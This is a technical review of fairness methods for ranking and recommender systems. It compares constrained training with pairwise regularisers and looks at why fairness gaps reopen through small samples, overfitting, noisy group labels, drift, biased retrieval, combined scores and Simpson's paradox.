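In four tasks, one method did at least as well as the other on both measures and better on at least one. That method was constrained training in three of them (simulated ranking, toxic comments and law school) and the regulariser in the fourth, expert search. In the other three tasks, each method did better on one measure, so the choice is a matter of preference. In the crime ranking, for example, constrained training left a gap of 0.04, compared with the regulariser's 0.10, but lost ten more points of accuracy.

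The law school result is the most favourable to constraints. The constrained model closed nearly all of a 30-point gap with almost no increase in error, while the regulariser left a larger gap and raised the error by about 18%. The expert search result is less informative about either method. Without a fairness term, the model ranked a female expert above a male non-expert 99% of the time and a male expert above a female non-expert 3% of the time, so it was sorting mainly by gender. Its overall accuracy was close to chance, as was that of both fairer models.

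Constrained training did not reliably keep the gap within the stated limit of 0.01. To two decimal places, it met the limit on the test data in three of the seven tasks, and in expert search the gap was ten times the limit. The figures do not distinguish failures in training from gaps that reopened on new data. The limit did have an effect, since the constrained gap was 0.04 or less in the six tasks other than expert search. Unlike the regulariser, it also gave the researchers a standard by which they could see that four of the models had failed.

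Another experiment suggests that the constrained search can produce a poor model. On the simulated data, Narasimhan and colleagues limited the intra-group gap as well as the inter-group one. The larger of the two gaps fell from 0.28 to 0.05 on test data, but accuracy fell from 0.92 to 0.75. An alternative that maximised the lowest accuracies, with no stated limit, reached the same gap with an accuracy of 0.89. A simple linear ranker could therefore be much more accurate with the same test gap.

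The researchers who ran this comparison had also developed the constrained method, and some of their choices favoured it. They tested the regulariser only with the fixed weight of 1 given in the recommender paper. They chose its step size to minimise the penalised objective on separate validation data. For constrained training, they chose the step size that best balanced accuracy against violations of the real constraint, and used the same validation data to pick the models for the mixture. A regulariser with a tuned weight might have done better, though tuning would have required testing several weights. The published figures also have no error bars, so differences of one point, like those in the expert search, may be due to chance.

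None of the tasks resembles a production recommender. The crime and expert-search rankers were linear, the business ranker had ten hidden units, and only the comment ranker was a convolutional network of the kind then common in practice. The tasks also lacked pairs from a randomised experiment, which the regulariser used at Google.

### Constrained training of deep networks since 2025

Existing theory does not yet cover the networks that companies use. Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, reviewed recent algorithms and concluded that none has guarantees for the general problem. An algorithm for that problem would have to estimate both the loss and the constraints from samples, allow inequalities such as "at most ε", and handle functions that are neither convex nor smooth.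 Only three of the algorithms they reviewed accept sampled inequality constraints, and two of those require a smooth loss. Networks built from the common ReLU unit, which outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through, generally don't meet that requirement because the unit has a kink at zero.

The researchers tried those three anyway, along with a simpler variant of one of them. They trained a small network to predict whether people in Oklahoma earned more than $50,000, and limited the difference in average loss between white and non-white people. This constraint was itself a surrogate, chosen because it is continuous. Over ten runs, the methods based on an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a squared penalty to the usual multiplier term, gave the best compromise. One of them reduced a test measure of differences in true and false positive rates from 0.155 to 0.108, while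 the error rate rose from 20.9% to 22.3%. A penalty with a tuned weight reached 0.141, with an error rate of 21.1%. The proof for the more successful method covers only linear constraints, and these were nonlinear.

In Kliachkin and colleagues' second experiment, with five groups defined by marital status in Virginia, the tuned penalty performed about as well as the constrained methods. They found that it needed preliminary runs to set the weight and that its results were sensitive to the weight chosen. This agrees with the digit and probability experiments. A well-chosen penalty can match constrained training, and the main advantage of constrained training is that it avoids the search for a penalty weight.

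Some newer methods do have provable guarantees, but weaker ones. *Single-loop Algorithms for Stochastic Non-Convex Optimization with Weakly-Convex Constraints* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves that its method comes close to a KKT (Karush-Kuhn-Tucker) point, where the constraints hold and no small adjustment of the model lowers the loss without breaking them. A much better model may still exist further away. The number of steps grows with 1/κ⁶, where κ is the accepted error, so halving the error can take 64 times as many steps.

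The method uses a penalty with a fixed weight, applied only to the amount by which each constraint exceeds its limit, as in the repaired cosine problem. Its proof requires the violation to have a slope of at least some fixed size wherever a constraint is broken, so that some direction always reduces the violation. The weight must also be large enough for the penalty's slope to outweigh the slope of the loss. The repaired cosine problem fails the first requirement at x = π/2, where the slope of sin(x) is zero. If training starts above x ≈ 1.11, it moves away from the answer and stops at π/2, with the constraint fully broken.

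Yang and colleagues found that a condition of this sort held along the path that training took in their experiments, but nobody can check it for a large network beforehand. Their theorem also requires weak convexity, which allows kinks that point downwards, as at the bottom of a V, but excludes those that point upwards. ReLU networks generally have both. One of their experiments is nevertheless close to fair ranking. They maximised a smoothed form of pairwise accuracy while limiting the difference between two groups' true and false positive rates at a series of thresholds. The limits applied to smoothed rates, which could still differ from the real ones.

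Troxell and colleagues took another route in 2026 and built the constraint into the network. Their fairness layer comes after the final output. It takes the raw scores z for a batch of examples and returns the closest scores p that satisfy the rule:

minimise Σ(pᵢ − zᵢ)² subject to |average p in group 0 − average p in group 1| ≤ ε.

The network trains with the layer in place, so it learns to make good predictions under the constraint. For a large batch, the layer ensures that the result satisfies the rule whatever the network's weights, and the network need not be convex. One test required a standard image network to detect smiles in photographs of faces while keeping the groups' average scores within 0.001 of each other. With the layer, the network was right 90.4% of the time, compared with 50.0%, no better than guessing, with a penalty heavy enough to meet the same limit.

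However, the guarantee applies to average scores, and equal averages do not ensure equal pairwise accuracy. In the four-pair example, group 0's scores average 0.55 and group 1's average 0.40. With ε = 0, the layer subtracts 0.075 from every group 0 score and adds 0.075 to every group 1 score. This has the same effect as the uniform shift of 0.15 in that example, which left both groups with an accuracy of 50%, but the layer does not guarantee that the two accuracies will match.

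A layer could not simply enforce pairwise accuracy instead, because the rule would have to refer to the clicked item, and nobody has clicked yet when the system serves a page. Even the rule on averages requires knowing every item's group when serving a page, whereas Google knew the group of only a small percentage of its items and needed labels only in training.

Small groups cause a further difficulty, because fairness in every batch does not add up to fairness overall when the mix of groups varies. Troxell and colleagues bound the overall gap by

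ε + d × R × (1/p + 1/(1 − p)),

where p is one group's overall share, d is the largest deviation of any batch from that share, and R is the largest average score in absolute value. For scores between 0 and 1 and a subgroup that makes up 0.2% of items, like the one in Google's recommender, a deviation of only 0.1 percentage points adds as much as 0.5 to the bound. Keeping the shares constant would remove the extra term, but a batch then needs at least 500 items to contain even one from the subgroup. For smaller batches, the researchers use a multiplier that continues to adjust while the model is in service. It holds the average of the batches' gaps to ε in the long run, and lets any single batch exceed it.

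## Why a gap closed in training can reopen on new data

Even if training closes the accuracy gap, the gap may return once the ranker is in use. The training pairs may be too few or have wrong group labels, the model may have memorised them, or users and items may have changed since training.

### How many pairs a measurement needs

Suppose a ranker's true pairwise accuracy is 70% for both groups, and a team checks it on n pairs per group. Each measured accuracy varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 / n). The fairness gap is the difference between two such figures, so its standard deviation is √(0.42 / n). About 95% of samples give a gap within 1.96 standard deviations of the true one. For n = 1,000, that is

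1.96 × √(0.42 / 1,000) ≈ 0.04,

or four percentage points either way. The error shrinks only with the square root of n, so bringing it down to one point takes sixteen times as many pairs:

n = 0.42 × (1.96 / 0.01)² ≈ 16,000 per group.

Inter-group pairs are rare when one group is small. If 0.2% of candidates belong to the subgroup, the chance that two random candidates come from different groups is 2 × 0.002 × 0.998, or about 0.4%. The team needs 32,000 such pairs, half of them with the subgroup's item clicked, so it must collect about 32,000 / 0.004 = 8 million clicked pairs. This takes many more than 8 million queries, because most queries in the experiment end without a click on either item.

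This calculation treats the pairs as independent and assumes that users click the subgroup's item in half of the inter-group pairs. Beutel and colleagues found that users chose it less often at nearly every level of engagement. If they chose it a third of the time, the total would rise to about 9 million. Measuring the gap separately at four equally common levels of engagement would take four times as many pairs.

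The 0.2% is also uncertain because it is the subgroup's share of all items, not of candidates. If the two shares were equal, only about four random pairs in a million would contain two subgroup items, yet the researchers reported an intra-group accuracy for the subgroup. Subgroup items were probably either more common among candidates, which would reduce the 8 million, or concentrated in certain users' lists, which would slightly increase it.

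The number of pairs matters for interpreting Google's result. At an accuracy of about 70%, the remaining 2.6% advantage for other items is a gap of 1.8 percentage points. With 1,000 pairs per group, the margin of error would be about four points, so the true gap could be anywhere from six points against the subgroup to two points in its favour. Distinguishing a 1.8-point gap from zero would take about 5,000 pairs per group.

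Classifiers show the same instability. For each of several datasets, Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, trained one model and repeatedly measured its fairness on random samples of 1,000 data points. The same model's results varied widely between samples.

### Penalties computed on small batches

Training re-estimates the correlation penalty on a new minibatch at every step. If the true correlation is zero, the estimate from n pairs has a standard deviation of about 1/√n. The penalty takes the absolute value, so positive and negative errors cannot cancel. A model with no true correlation would therefore receive an average penalty of about 0.10 on batches of 64 inter-group pairs and about 0.025 on batches of 1,024.

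*Metrizing Fairness* (2022) proves a similar result for a family of distances between score distributions, including MMD. On average, a penalty computed from a sample is at least as large as the true penalty, and it is generally larger even when the two groups' score distributions are identical.

The noise can also reverse the direction of a training step. If the true correlation is 0.05, a batch of 64 pairs gives it the wrong sign about a third of the time, and the step then favours the group already ahead. With 1,024 pairs, this happens about one time in twenty. As the correlation approaches zero, steps in the wrong direction cancel out more of the steps in the right direction. Even a large fixed weight will therefore generally leave some correlation when training on noisy batches, although it could hold the correlation at zero if the correlation were computed exactly.

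Experiments give a rough idea of the batch size needed. *fairret* (2023) compared a fairness penalty's average over batches with its value on all 39,133 test examples. The two were close for batches of about 1,024 or more, but very small batches made the penalty mostly meaningless, since some contained nobody from one of the groups. *A Stochastic Optimization Framework for Fair Risk Minimization* (2021) tested batches of 1 to 64 on the Adult data. With one example per batch, none of the three rival methods beat a naive baseline. The paper's own method, which has a convergence proof for small batches, did almost as well with four examples per batch as with the full data.

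Training with small batches can still produce fair models. The method in *FairGrad* (2022) produced fair linear models on celebrity photographs at every batch size its developers tried. They still recommend larger batches where possible, because fairness varied slightly less with them.

The MMD penalty can be corrected exactly. The usual formula compares each margin with itself, which always gives a similarity of 1 and inflates the averages within groups. *Metrizing Fairness* leaves out these self-comparisons and extends each batch until it contains at least two examples from each group. This makes the estimate of the squared MMD correct on average. With suitable step sizes, training then converges in expectation to a point where the slope of the objective is zero, although this need not be the best model.

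### Models that memorise their training data

A penalty can be exact on the training data and still fail on new data if the model has memorised the training data. Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime*, tested this with MinDiff, Google's MMD penalty, on image classifiers of different sizes. They measured the gap between groups in false negative rate, the share of positive examples a classifier misses.

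Their first dataset, Waterbirds, contains pictures of birds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. The classifier has to recognise waterbirds, most of which appear on water, and the background serves as the group. The researchers passed 4,795 training images through a fixed, pre-trained network, expanded the output into 10 to 10,000 random features, and trained a simple classifier on those features.

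The second dataset, CelebA, contains 202,599 photographs of celebrities. The task is to recognise blond hair, and the groups are men and women. Only 15% of the photographs show blond people, and only 6% of those show men, so ordinary models miss blond men much more often than blond women. Here the researchers trained a complete image network and varied its width (the number of channels in its first block) from 1 to 64.

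Without the penalty, training error reached zero at 400 features on Waterbirds and at a width of 11 on CelebA. Below these sizes, MinDiff narrowed the gap on test data. Above them, it made almost no difference. These are the CelebA results for a small network and the largest one, with a penalty weight of 1.5:

| Width | Gap without penalty | Gap with penalty | Error without penalty | Error with penalty |
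|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48.8 points | 37.1 points | 4.7% | 5.5% |
| 64 | 42.5 points | 41.6 points | 5.0% | 5.4% |

After about 20,000 of the 48,000 training steps, a large network classified every training image correctly. It no longer missed any blond men or women, so its training gap was zero and the penalty had nothing left to reduce, but the gap on new photographs was still above 40 points. Veldanda and colleagues note that this does not apply to demographic parity, because a network that fits the training data perfectly still gives the groups different rates of positive predictions when their true rates differ.

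The two Google penalties would behave differently on memorised pairs. Suppose every margin is 0.999 when the clicked item is from group 1 and 0.998 when it is from group 0. With a kernel length of 0.1, the MMD is 0.0002, so that penalty has almost no effect. The correlation is still 1, because it is measured relative to the spread of the margins. The correlation penalty would therefore still influence training, but it would act on a difference that affects no ranking and gives no information about new pairs.

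Veldanda and colleagues tried three main remedies. Early stopping ends training when the loss on validation data begins to rise. Weight decay penalises large parameters. Flooding pushes the main training loss back up whenever it falls below a set level, so the model never fits the training data perfectly. To compare the remedies, the researchers chose a separate decision threshold for each of the two groups so that the gap was at most 10 points, then measured the error on test data.

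For the largest CelebA network, this error was 5.76% without MinDiff and 6.07% with it. Adding early stopping to MinDiff reduced the error to 4.70%, and flooding reduced it to 4.67%. Light weight decay reduced it to 5.08%, but heavier weight decay raised it to 6.57%. On Waterbirds, early stopping and weight decay worked well, while flooding helped only a little. The published comparison did not test these remedies without MinDiff, so it does not fully separate their effects from MinDiff's. But with early stopping, the error fell from 5.45% to 4.70% as the weight of the MinDiff penalty rose from 0.5 to 1.5, which suggests that the penalty contributed.

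Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025) study the problem more generally in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*. They define the fairness generalisation error as the expected gap on new data minus the gap on the training data. They trained neural networks on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, and found this error with every method they tested, especially when there was little data. With some fairness penalties, the error was twice as large as with ordinary training.

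They also prove upper bounds on the error. For a gap in average predictions between 0 and 1, the simplest bound is

√( (n/2) × E[(1/(n₀ + 2) + 1/(n₁ + 2))²] × I ),

where n is the number of training examples, n₀ and n₁ are the numbers from each group, and E denotes an average over possible training sets. I is the mutual information between the trained model and the features and group labels it learned from. It is large when the model has memorised a lot about them. With 1,000 examples and the same I, a split of 990 to 10 gives a bound about 21 times as high as an even split. For equalised odds, which requires equal true and false positive rates, the bound depends on the smallest combination of group and outcome.

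These bounds explain why small groups are vulnerable, but they would be hard to use to certify a production ranker. They describe the average over many possible training runs, and each data point in the paper's experiments required 1,050 runs. They also assume that examples are independent, but two pairs may share a user or an item.

Based on their theory, Laakom and colleagues drew half of each training batch from each group. With 2,500 training examples and gender as the group, this reduced the gap in average predictions on test data from 0.026 to 0.003 for one penalty, from 0.098 to 0.008 for a second, and only from 0.136 to 0.126 for a third. Less overfitting may not be the main reason for the gains, because the second penalty's gap without balancing was about 0.10 with both 250 and 2,500 examples, and a gap caused by overfitting should shrink as the data grow. Balanced batches probably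 also made the penalty more effective during training, as Google's rebalancing does for the correlation penalty.

### Whether click models overfit in the same way

Veldanda and colleagues trained on clean labels, with many passes over the same images. A recommender instead trains mainly on clicks. People with the same recorded features may or may not click the same item, so a model cannot predict every click unless it memorises individual examples.

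Click models also tend to be trained on each example only once. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding the Overfitting Phenomenon of Deep Click-Through Rate Prediction Models*, studied Alibaba's advertising system. Performance on new data rose throughout the first pass over the training data, then dropped sharply as soon as the second pass began. They suggest that this is why most industrial click models are trained for only one pass. A ranker trained this way is unlikely to fit all its clicks and make an MMD penalty ineffective the way the image classifiers did.

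The pairs used for the penalty are much scarcer than ordinary clicks. If training uses 1,024 inter-group pairs at every step, a pool of 32,000 lasts for 31 steps. A long run would go through the pool thousands of times, even if it used each ordinary click once. The model could then learn the subgroup items in the pool and close the gap only for those. Beutel and colleagues do not say how often they reused their pairs. Memorising the training pairs cannot explain the fall from 35.6% to 2.6%, because they tested the model on pairs that the penalty had not used. But the test pairs came from the same experiment as the training pairs, and the same items could appear in both.

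The remedies for overfitting may not carry over either. In Alibaba's models, neither weight decay nor dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, prevented the drop at the second pass. The problem was linked to sparse features such as item identifiers. The less common half of all identifiers accounted for only 2.5% of occurrences. Merging or removing rare identifiers reduced the overfitting but also made the model less accurate.

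Researchers have since found ways to use click data more than once. *EST* (2026) describes a click model that resets its sparse-feature parameters at the start of each pass, using values from a production model trained on several trillion examples. This improved a measure of ranking accuracy by 0.44%. *Beyond One Epoch* (2026) uses a different method and reports gains from several passes on three public datasets. *Scaling Transformers for Discriminative Recommendation via Generative Pretraining* (2025) reports that overfitting can also occur within the first pass. These methods are designed to improve accuracy, not fairness. As repeated passes become more common, teams will have more reason to check whether a fairness penalty still works on new data.

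### Missing and mistaken group labels

A gap can also appear to close because the group labels are incomplete or wrong. The policy classifier's labels came from users who had volunteered their demographic details, and who may differ from other users. Suppose a tenth of a service's creators disclose their group. If the gap is 2 points among them and 12 points among the rest, the overall gap is 11 points, but the team will measure 2. Collecting more pairs from the same volunteers would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

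When a team guesses labels, even a low error rate can mean that most items labelled as a small subgroup don't belong to it. For example, if 200 of 100,000 items belong to the subgroup, a labelling model might find all 200 but also wrongly include 1% of the other items, which adds 998. About five of every six items labelled as subgroup are then wrong. If pairwise accuracy is 60% for clicked items truly in the subgroup and 80% for other clicked items, and users click true and mislabelled items equally often, the items labelled as subgroup will average about 77%. The measured gap is then about 3 points instead of 20, even before training.

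*Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents a method with a guarantee for this situation. AUC here is pairwise accuracy, measured on pairs of one positive and one negative example. The method requires that the AUC for each combination of groups be no higher than the overall AUC. Because the overall AUC is a weighted average of the AUCs for these combinations, they can all meet this requirement only if they are equal.

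Under their theorem, if a model meets the requirement for the recorded groups, no AUC for the true groups exceeds the overall AUC by more than γ. Here γ is an upper limit on how far the distribution of pairs under the recorded labels differs from the distribution under the true ones. If labelling errors leave each combination of groups as common as before, the share of pairs with a wrong label can serve as γ. With 2% of pairs mislabelled, an AUC for the true groups could then exceed the overall AUC by up to 2 points. In the example of the 200 items, most subgroup labels are wrong, so γ would be too large for the guarantee to be meaningful. The errors there also make the subgroup look six times as common as it is, so the condition for calculating γ this way does not hold.

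To remove the remaining excess, Wu and colleagues train the model to meet the requirement for every distribution of pairs within γ of the recorded one. They do this on a finite sample and replace the step function with a smooth surrogate, so the guarantee for the exact requirement no longer strictly applies. Small violations also matter more when a group is small. If pairs with a positive example from the subgroup make up 0.2% of all pairs, and every other combination is 0.1 points above the overall AUC, the subgroup's AUC can be 50 points below it.

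The researchers tested the method by randomly flipping between 10% and 50% of the group labels in three tabular datasets. Their measure of unfairness was the largest difference between any separate AUC and the overall one. On the Adult data, with gender as the group, the results were:

| Method | 10% of labels flipped | 50% of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness term | 0.079 | 0.077 |
| InterFairAUC | 0.038 | 0.037 |
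| MinimaxFairAUC | 0.035 | 0.038 |
| Wu and colleagues' method | 0.033 | 0.032 |

Their method had the smallest gap on all three datasets at every noise level. They say the rival methods got worse as the noise increased, but the Adult figures hardly changed. In the last column, half of all gender labels have been flipped at random, so the labels contain no information about gender, yet all three fairness methods still cut the gap by about half. Some of that improvement must have come from something other than the labels, such as a general change in how the models rank people. The figures therefore give only weak support for the claim that the method is robust to label errors. Its gap of about 3 points on test data also shows that the exact requirement did not hold there.

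### Drift and retraining

Accurate labels and a large sample describe the period when a team collected them. The data can later change in several ways, and each existing guarantee covers only some of these changes.

A gap can reopen when outcomes become more or less common in a group. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, prove that equal error rates stay equal after this change if the distribution of features among people with the same group and outcome stays the same. Suppose half the examples in each of two groups are positive, and a classifier accepts 80% of positive examples and 20% of negative ones in both. If the share of positives in one group rises to 60%, its acceptance rate rises from 50% to 56%. Demographic parity no longer holds, but the true and false positive rates are still equal across the groups.

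This favours measures like pairwise accuracy, which also depend on what the user chose. Asiaee and Aryan show that each group's AUC stays the same too, and intra-group accuracy is closely related to AUC. But their condition is a strong assumption for a recommender. If clicks in one group shift from long tutorials to short clips, the features of clicked items change and the theorem no longer applies. The theorem also assumes that the model stays fixed.

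Ehyaei and colleagues cover nearly the opposite case, calculating the largest gap a classifier could have if people's features shifted by up to a chosen distance while the mix of groups and outcomes stayed the same. They also provide versions of this calculation that account for a finite sample. The calculation assumes that the group labels and outcomes are correct, and someone has to choose the maximum shift. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) covers changes in the mix of groups, and its guarantees do not require knowing the future mix. All three papers address classifiers, and a recommender can undergo all these changes at once.

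A recommender also influences its own future training data. Google's ranker trained continuously on users' interactions with earlier recommendations. If such a ranker places a group's items too low, fewer people see them, and the next version trains on less evidence that anyone wants them. *Enhancing New-item Fairness in Dynamic Recommender Systems* (2025) studied a related problem using data from the games platform Steam. As new games entered the simulated system in stages, feedback worsened their initial disadvantage until they received very little exposure, even though users' interest in new games was generally growing.

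*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) argues that correcting unfairness at a single point in time may fail because continuing feedback can bring the disparity back. It recommends including fairness as a soft term in an objective that covers a longer period. The pairwise regulariser has no such long-term objective, but it can respond to drift if the team keeps it in continuous training and keeps collecting random pairs, which include items that the current ranker places low. A certificate for one fixed model would not correct for drift, nor would a constrained model that met its limit once and was never retrained.

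Detecting drift takes even more data than measuring a gap once. To estimate the change between two periods to within one percentage point, a team needs about 32,000 pairs per group in each period, or 16 million clicked pairs under the earlier assumptions. If a service needs months to collect that many pairs, its estimates will average over the changes it is trying to detect.

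## Why a fair ranking model need not make a fair recommender

Even if a ranker's pairwise accuracy is equal for two groups on new data, the recommendations may still be unfair. The ranker can only order the candidates that retrieval supplies, and the final order often combines several models' scores. Pairwise accuracy is also an average over many users, positions and items, so it can hide large differences among them.

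### Items that retrieval drops

Beutel and colleagues drew their random pairs from the retrieved candidates, assuming that retrieval was fair. Suppose instead that retrieval is unfair. Across 1,000 requests, each from a user who wants one particular item, it finds 90% of the wanted items from group A but only 10% of those from group B. The ranker treats both groups alike, and 60% of the wanted items it receives from each group reach the page.

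| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for an item from this group | 500 | 500 |
| Wanted item is among the candidates | 450 | 50 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Wanted item reaches the page | 270 | 30 |

The gap in pairwise accuracy is zero, yet users see the item they want nine times as often if it belongs to group A. Collecting more pairs would not reveal the problem, because the 450 missing group B items can never appear in a pair. The team would have to test retrieval separately, for example by showing a few users random items from the whole catalogue, even though they would not want most of them.

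Biased retrieval can also distort the metric. If group B's items must meet a higher standard to become candidates, those that remain will be unusually appealing, and the ranker may score them highly. It will then tend to order pairs correctly when the user clicks a group B item and incorrectly when the user clicks a group A item. The regulariser would then lower group B's scores, adding to the harm from retrieval.

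According to Hsu, DiCiccio and colleagues (2024) in *From Models to Systems*, the retrieval stage gets little attention because engineers choose its models mainly for speed, memory use and performance on a single outcome such as clicks, and because a separate team may run them. The paper, which studies fairness to users, finds that retrieval can be the bottleneck even when every later stage is fair. Testing each stage alone is also not enough, since *On component interactions in two-stage recommender systems* (2021) found that interactions between retrieval and ranking significantly affected results in various experiments.

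### Fair scores that combine into an unfair ranking

Many recommenders multiply several predictions to get a final score. *Practical Compositional Fairness* (Wang, Thain and colleagues, 2021), a paper from Google, shows that this can produce an unfair ranking even when each component is fair. In its example, a system ranks four books by the probability of a click times the predicted rating after a click.

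| Author of book | Click score | Rating score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-white | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| Non-white | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| White | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| White | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |

Ranking the four books by either score alone puts books by non-white authors first and last and books by white authors second and third, so both groups have an average position of 2.5. Ranking them by the product of the two scores puts both books by white authors on top. Each book's two scores add up to 0.5, but multiplying them favours balanced scores over one high and one low.

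The separate rankings are fair only if exposure depends on average position, or on whether a book is in the top or bottom half. If first place gets much more attention than second, the separate rankings favour non-white authors, and the product reverses that advantage.

The same can happen to pairwise accuracy. In a second example from Wang and colleagues, each group has two clicked and two unclicked items:

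| Items | First score | Second score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked, group A | 1 and 4 | 4 and 1 | 4 and 4 |
| Clicked, group B | 1 and 4 | 1 and 4 | 1 and 16 |
| Unclicked, either group | 2 and 3 | 3 and 2 | 6 and 6 |

Ranking by either score alone gives an inter-group accuracy of 50% for both groups, because a clicked item with a score of 4 ranks above both unclicked items and one with a score of 1 ranks above neither. Ranking by the product of the scores gives 0% for group A and still 50% for group B, because each of group A's clicked items has one score of 4 and one of 1, while each of group B's has the same score twice.

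Wang and colleagues prove that fairness of exposure carries over under certain conditions. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If both groups have the same median log score in each component, and the log scores and their sums have symmetric distributions, the medians of the combined scores also match, because the median of a symmetric distribution equals its mean and the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. The four books don't meet the median condition. Both groups have an average click score of 0.25, but the median log score corresponds to a click score of 0.20 for non-white authors and about 0.245 for white authors.

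As printed, the theorem for pairwise accuracy requires the accuracy of the product of two scores to equal the sum of their separate accuracies. No useful system can meet this condition, because the sum exceeds 100% if both accuracies are above 50%. But the main intended case is sound. If two positive scores order every inter-group pair in the same way, their product does too, so equal accuracy in the components gives equal accuracy overall.

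The components of real recommenders rarely agree completely, so Wang and colleagues tested a large production system that multiplied a click prediction by two predictions of satisfaction. Inter-group accuracy was 58.6% for one group and 74.1% for the other. They simulated a correction by editing recorded scores so that the two groups' margins had the same distribution within a component. They then trained models with the MMD penalty on each component separately.

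| Components corrected | Overall gap in the simulation | Overall gap after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5 points | not reported |
| Click | 9.4 points | 8.0 points |
| Satisfaction 1 | 7.4 points | 8.8 points |
| Satisfaction 2 | 12.1 points | 6.7 points |
| All three | 2.2 points | 1.3 points |

Correcting the components separately therefore removed most of the gap, but only when the researchers corrected all of them. In the last row of the simulation, every component had a gap of exactly zero, so the remaining 2.2 points came entirely from combining them. The trained models used slightly different data, so the two columns are only roughly comparable.

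Wang and colleagues attribute the good result to correlation between the components. In their artificial data, matching the groups' distributions in both components cut a normalised gap in exposure from 0.53 to 0.04 when the two scores were independent. When a high first score tended to go with a low second score in one group, the gap fell only from 0.54 to 0.25. A simpler correction, which equalised only means and standard deviations, left a gap of 0.15 when applied to the second component alone and 0.39 when applied to both.

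The recommender paper avoids this problem within its own ranker by computing margins from the combined score. That protection ends if another team later adds a score or re-ranks the results.

The weights that combine the scores can also be unfair to users. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a job site where one group prefers attractive-sounding jobs and another prefers jobs that suit their background. A single set of weights may serve the larger group better, even if the click and application models are both accurate. Their upper bound on the resulting gap includes two terms that remain even when the models predict perfectly.

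### Simpson's paradox

Pairwise accuracy pools pairs from all users, which can reverse a gap between groups. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every subgroup reverses in the combined data. In a well-known case, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted a higher share of male than female applicants to its graduate programmes, but men had more often applied to departments with higher admission rates. Within departments, women had a slight advantage.

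Prost, Packer and colleagues (2022) found the same effect in recommendations in *Simpson's Paradox in Recommender Fairness*. Their example has a frequent user, a casual user and two groups of items, Orange and Blue. For each user, the relevant Blue items rank above the relevant Orange ones. But across both users, relevant Orange items have an average position of 4.3 and Blue ones 4.7, so Orange appears ahead. This reversal occurs because the system ranks relevant items lower for the casual user, perhaps for lack of data, and more of the Blue items are relevant to that user.

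The example uses positions, but Prost and colleagues class the recommender paper's metric as a pooled one too. These invented figures show the paradox in pairwise accuracy:

| Users | Clicked item is Blue | Clicked item is Orange |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 90% of 20 pairs | 85% of 80 pairs |
| Casual | 70% of 80 pairs | 65% of 20 pairs |
| All | 74% of 100 pairs | 81% of 100 pairs |

Orange is five points behind with each kind of user but seven points ahead overall. If the average margins follow the same pattern, the regulariser will lower Orange's scores and increase its disadvantage with each kind of user.

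Prost and colleagues derive an exact formula for the pooled gap in exposure, where exposure is the attention an item's position receives. For user u, let c₀ and c₁ be the numbers of relevant items from the two groups, and let C₀ and C₁ be the totals over all users. The pooled gap is the sum over users of

(1/C₀ + 1/C₁) × c₀c₁/(c₀ + c₁) × user gap + (c₁/C₁ − c₀/C₀) × r × performance.

The user gap is the difference between the groups in the average exposure of items relevant to that user. Performance is the average exposure of relevant items minus that of irrelevant ones, and r is the share of items irrelevant to the user. The second part can create a pooled gap even when every user gap is zero. It is zero if each user accounts for the same share of both groups' relevant items.

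Computing the user gaps directly requires knowing several relevant items per user, but a randomised experiment usually reveals at most one. Prost and colleagues therefore choose user characteristics, such as activity or country, and reweight the clicks so that these characteristics have the same distribution for both groups of items. In the table above, weighting frequent and casual users equally gives 80% for Blue and 75% for Orange, which recovers the five-point gap.

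In 160 simulations, the pooled gap differed from the true average user gap by 4.0 percentage points on average, and the reweighted estimate differed by 0.9 points. On a real recommender, reweighting reversed the result. The group with less exposure overall had more exposure among similar users. The researchers chose the characteristics from their experience with the product, so differences they left out could still affect the estimate.

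The pooled gap can reflect real harm, though. If a group's audience is mostly people the system serves badly, the group's creators lose views, and reweighting removes that loss from the measurement. Prost and colleagues leave the choice between the two measures to the practitioner.

### Changes nobody sees and subgroups nobody measures

Pairwise accuracy also weights every position equally. On a list of 500 candidates, moving a wanted item from position 400 to 300 raises its pairwise accuracy by 20 percentage points, but a user who sees only the top ten will not notice. Moving it from position 12 to 10 adds 0.4 points but brings it into the top ten. A ranker could therefore close a four-point gap between groups by moving a fifth of one group's wanted items from position 400 to 300, without changing what any user sees.

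*Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings* (Schumacher, Sikdar and colleagues, 2022) lists thirteen desirable properties for these metrics. One, called deepness, requires a swap near the top of a ranking to affect the metric more than a swap lower down. Neither pairwise accuracy nor pairwise statistical parity, a related metric that ignores relevance, has this property.

The metric also depends on items far below the visible list, which makes it hard for outsiders to check. When Raj and Ekstrand measured it for book recommendations, they had to score 10,000 unrated books for each test book. They could not compute it for academic search systems because they had neither the full rankings nor the scores.

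A protected group's overall accuracy can also hide differences between its subgroups. Suppose 90% of a group's clicked items come from a subgroup with 82% accuracy and 10% from another with 62%. The group's overall accuracy is 80%, the same as that of a second group with 80%, even though the smaller subgroup is far behind. The table of accuracies in *Pairwise Fairness for Ranking and Regression* would show this if the team labelled the subgroups separately. But if the smaller subgroup made up 0.02% of candidates, measuring its inter-group gap to within one point would take about 80 million clicked pairs under the earlier assumptions, ten times as many as for a group of 0.2%.

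Rampisela (2025), in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, notes that recommendations can be fair by gender and by age separately, yet extremely unfair to particular combinations of the two. *A Versatile Framework for Evaluating Ranked Lists* (2022) offers a way to measure fairness across such combinations. According to the paper, earlier work on pair-based measures had compared only protected and unprotected groups.

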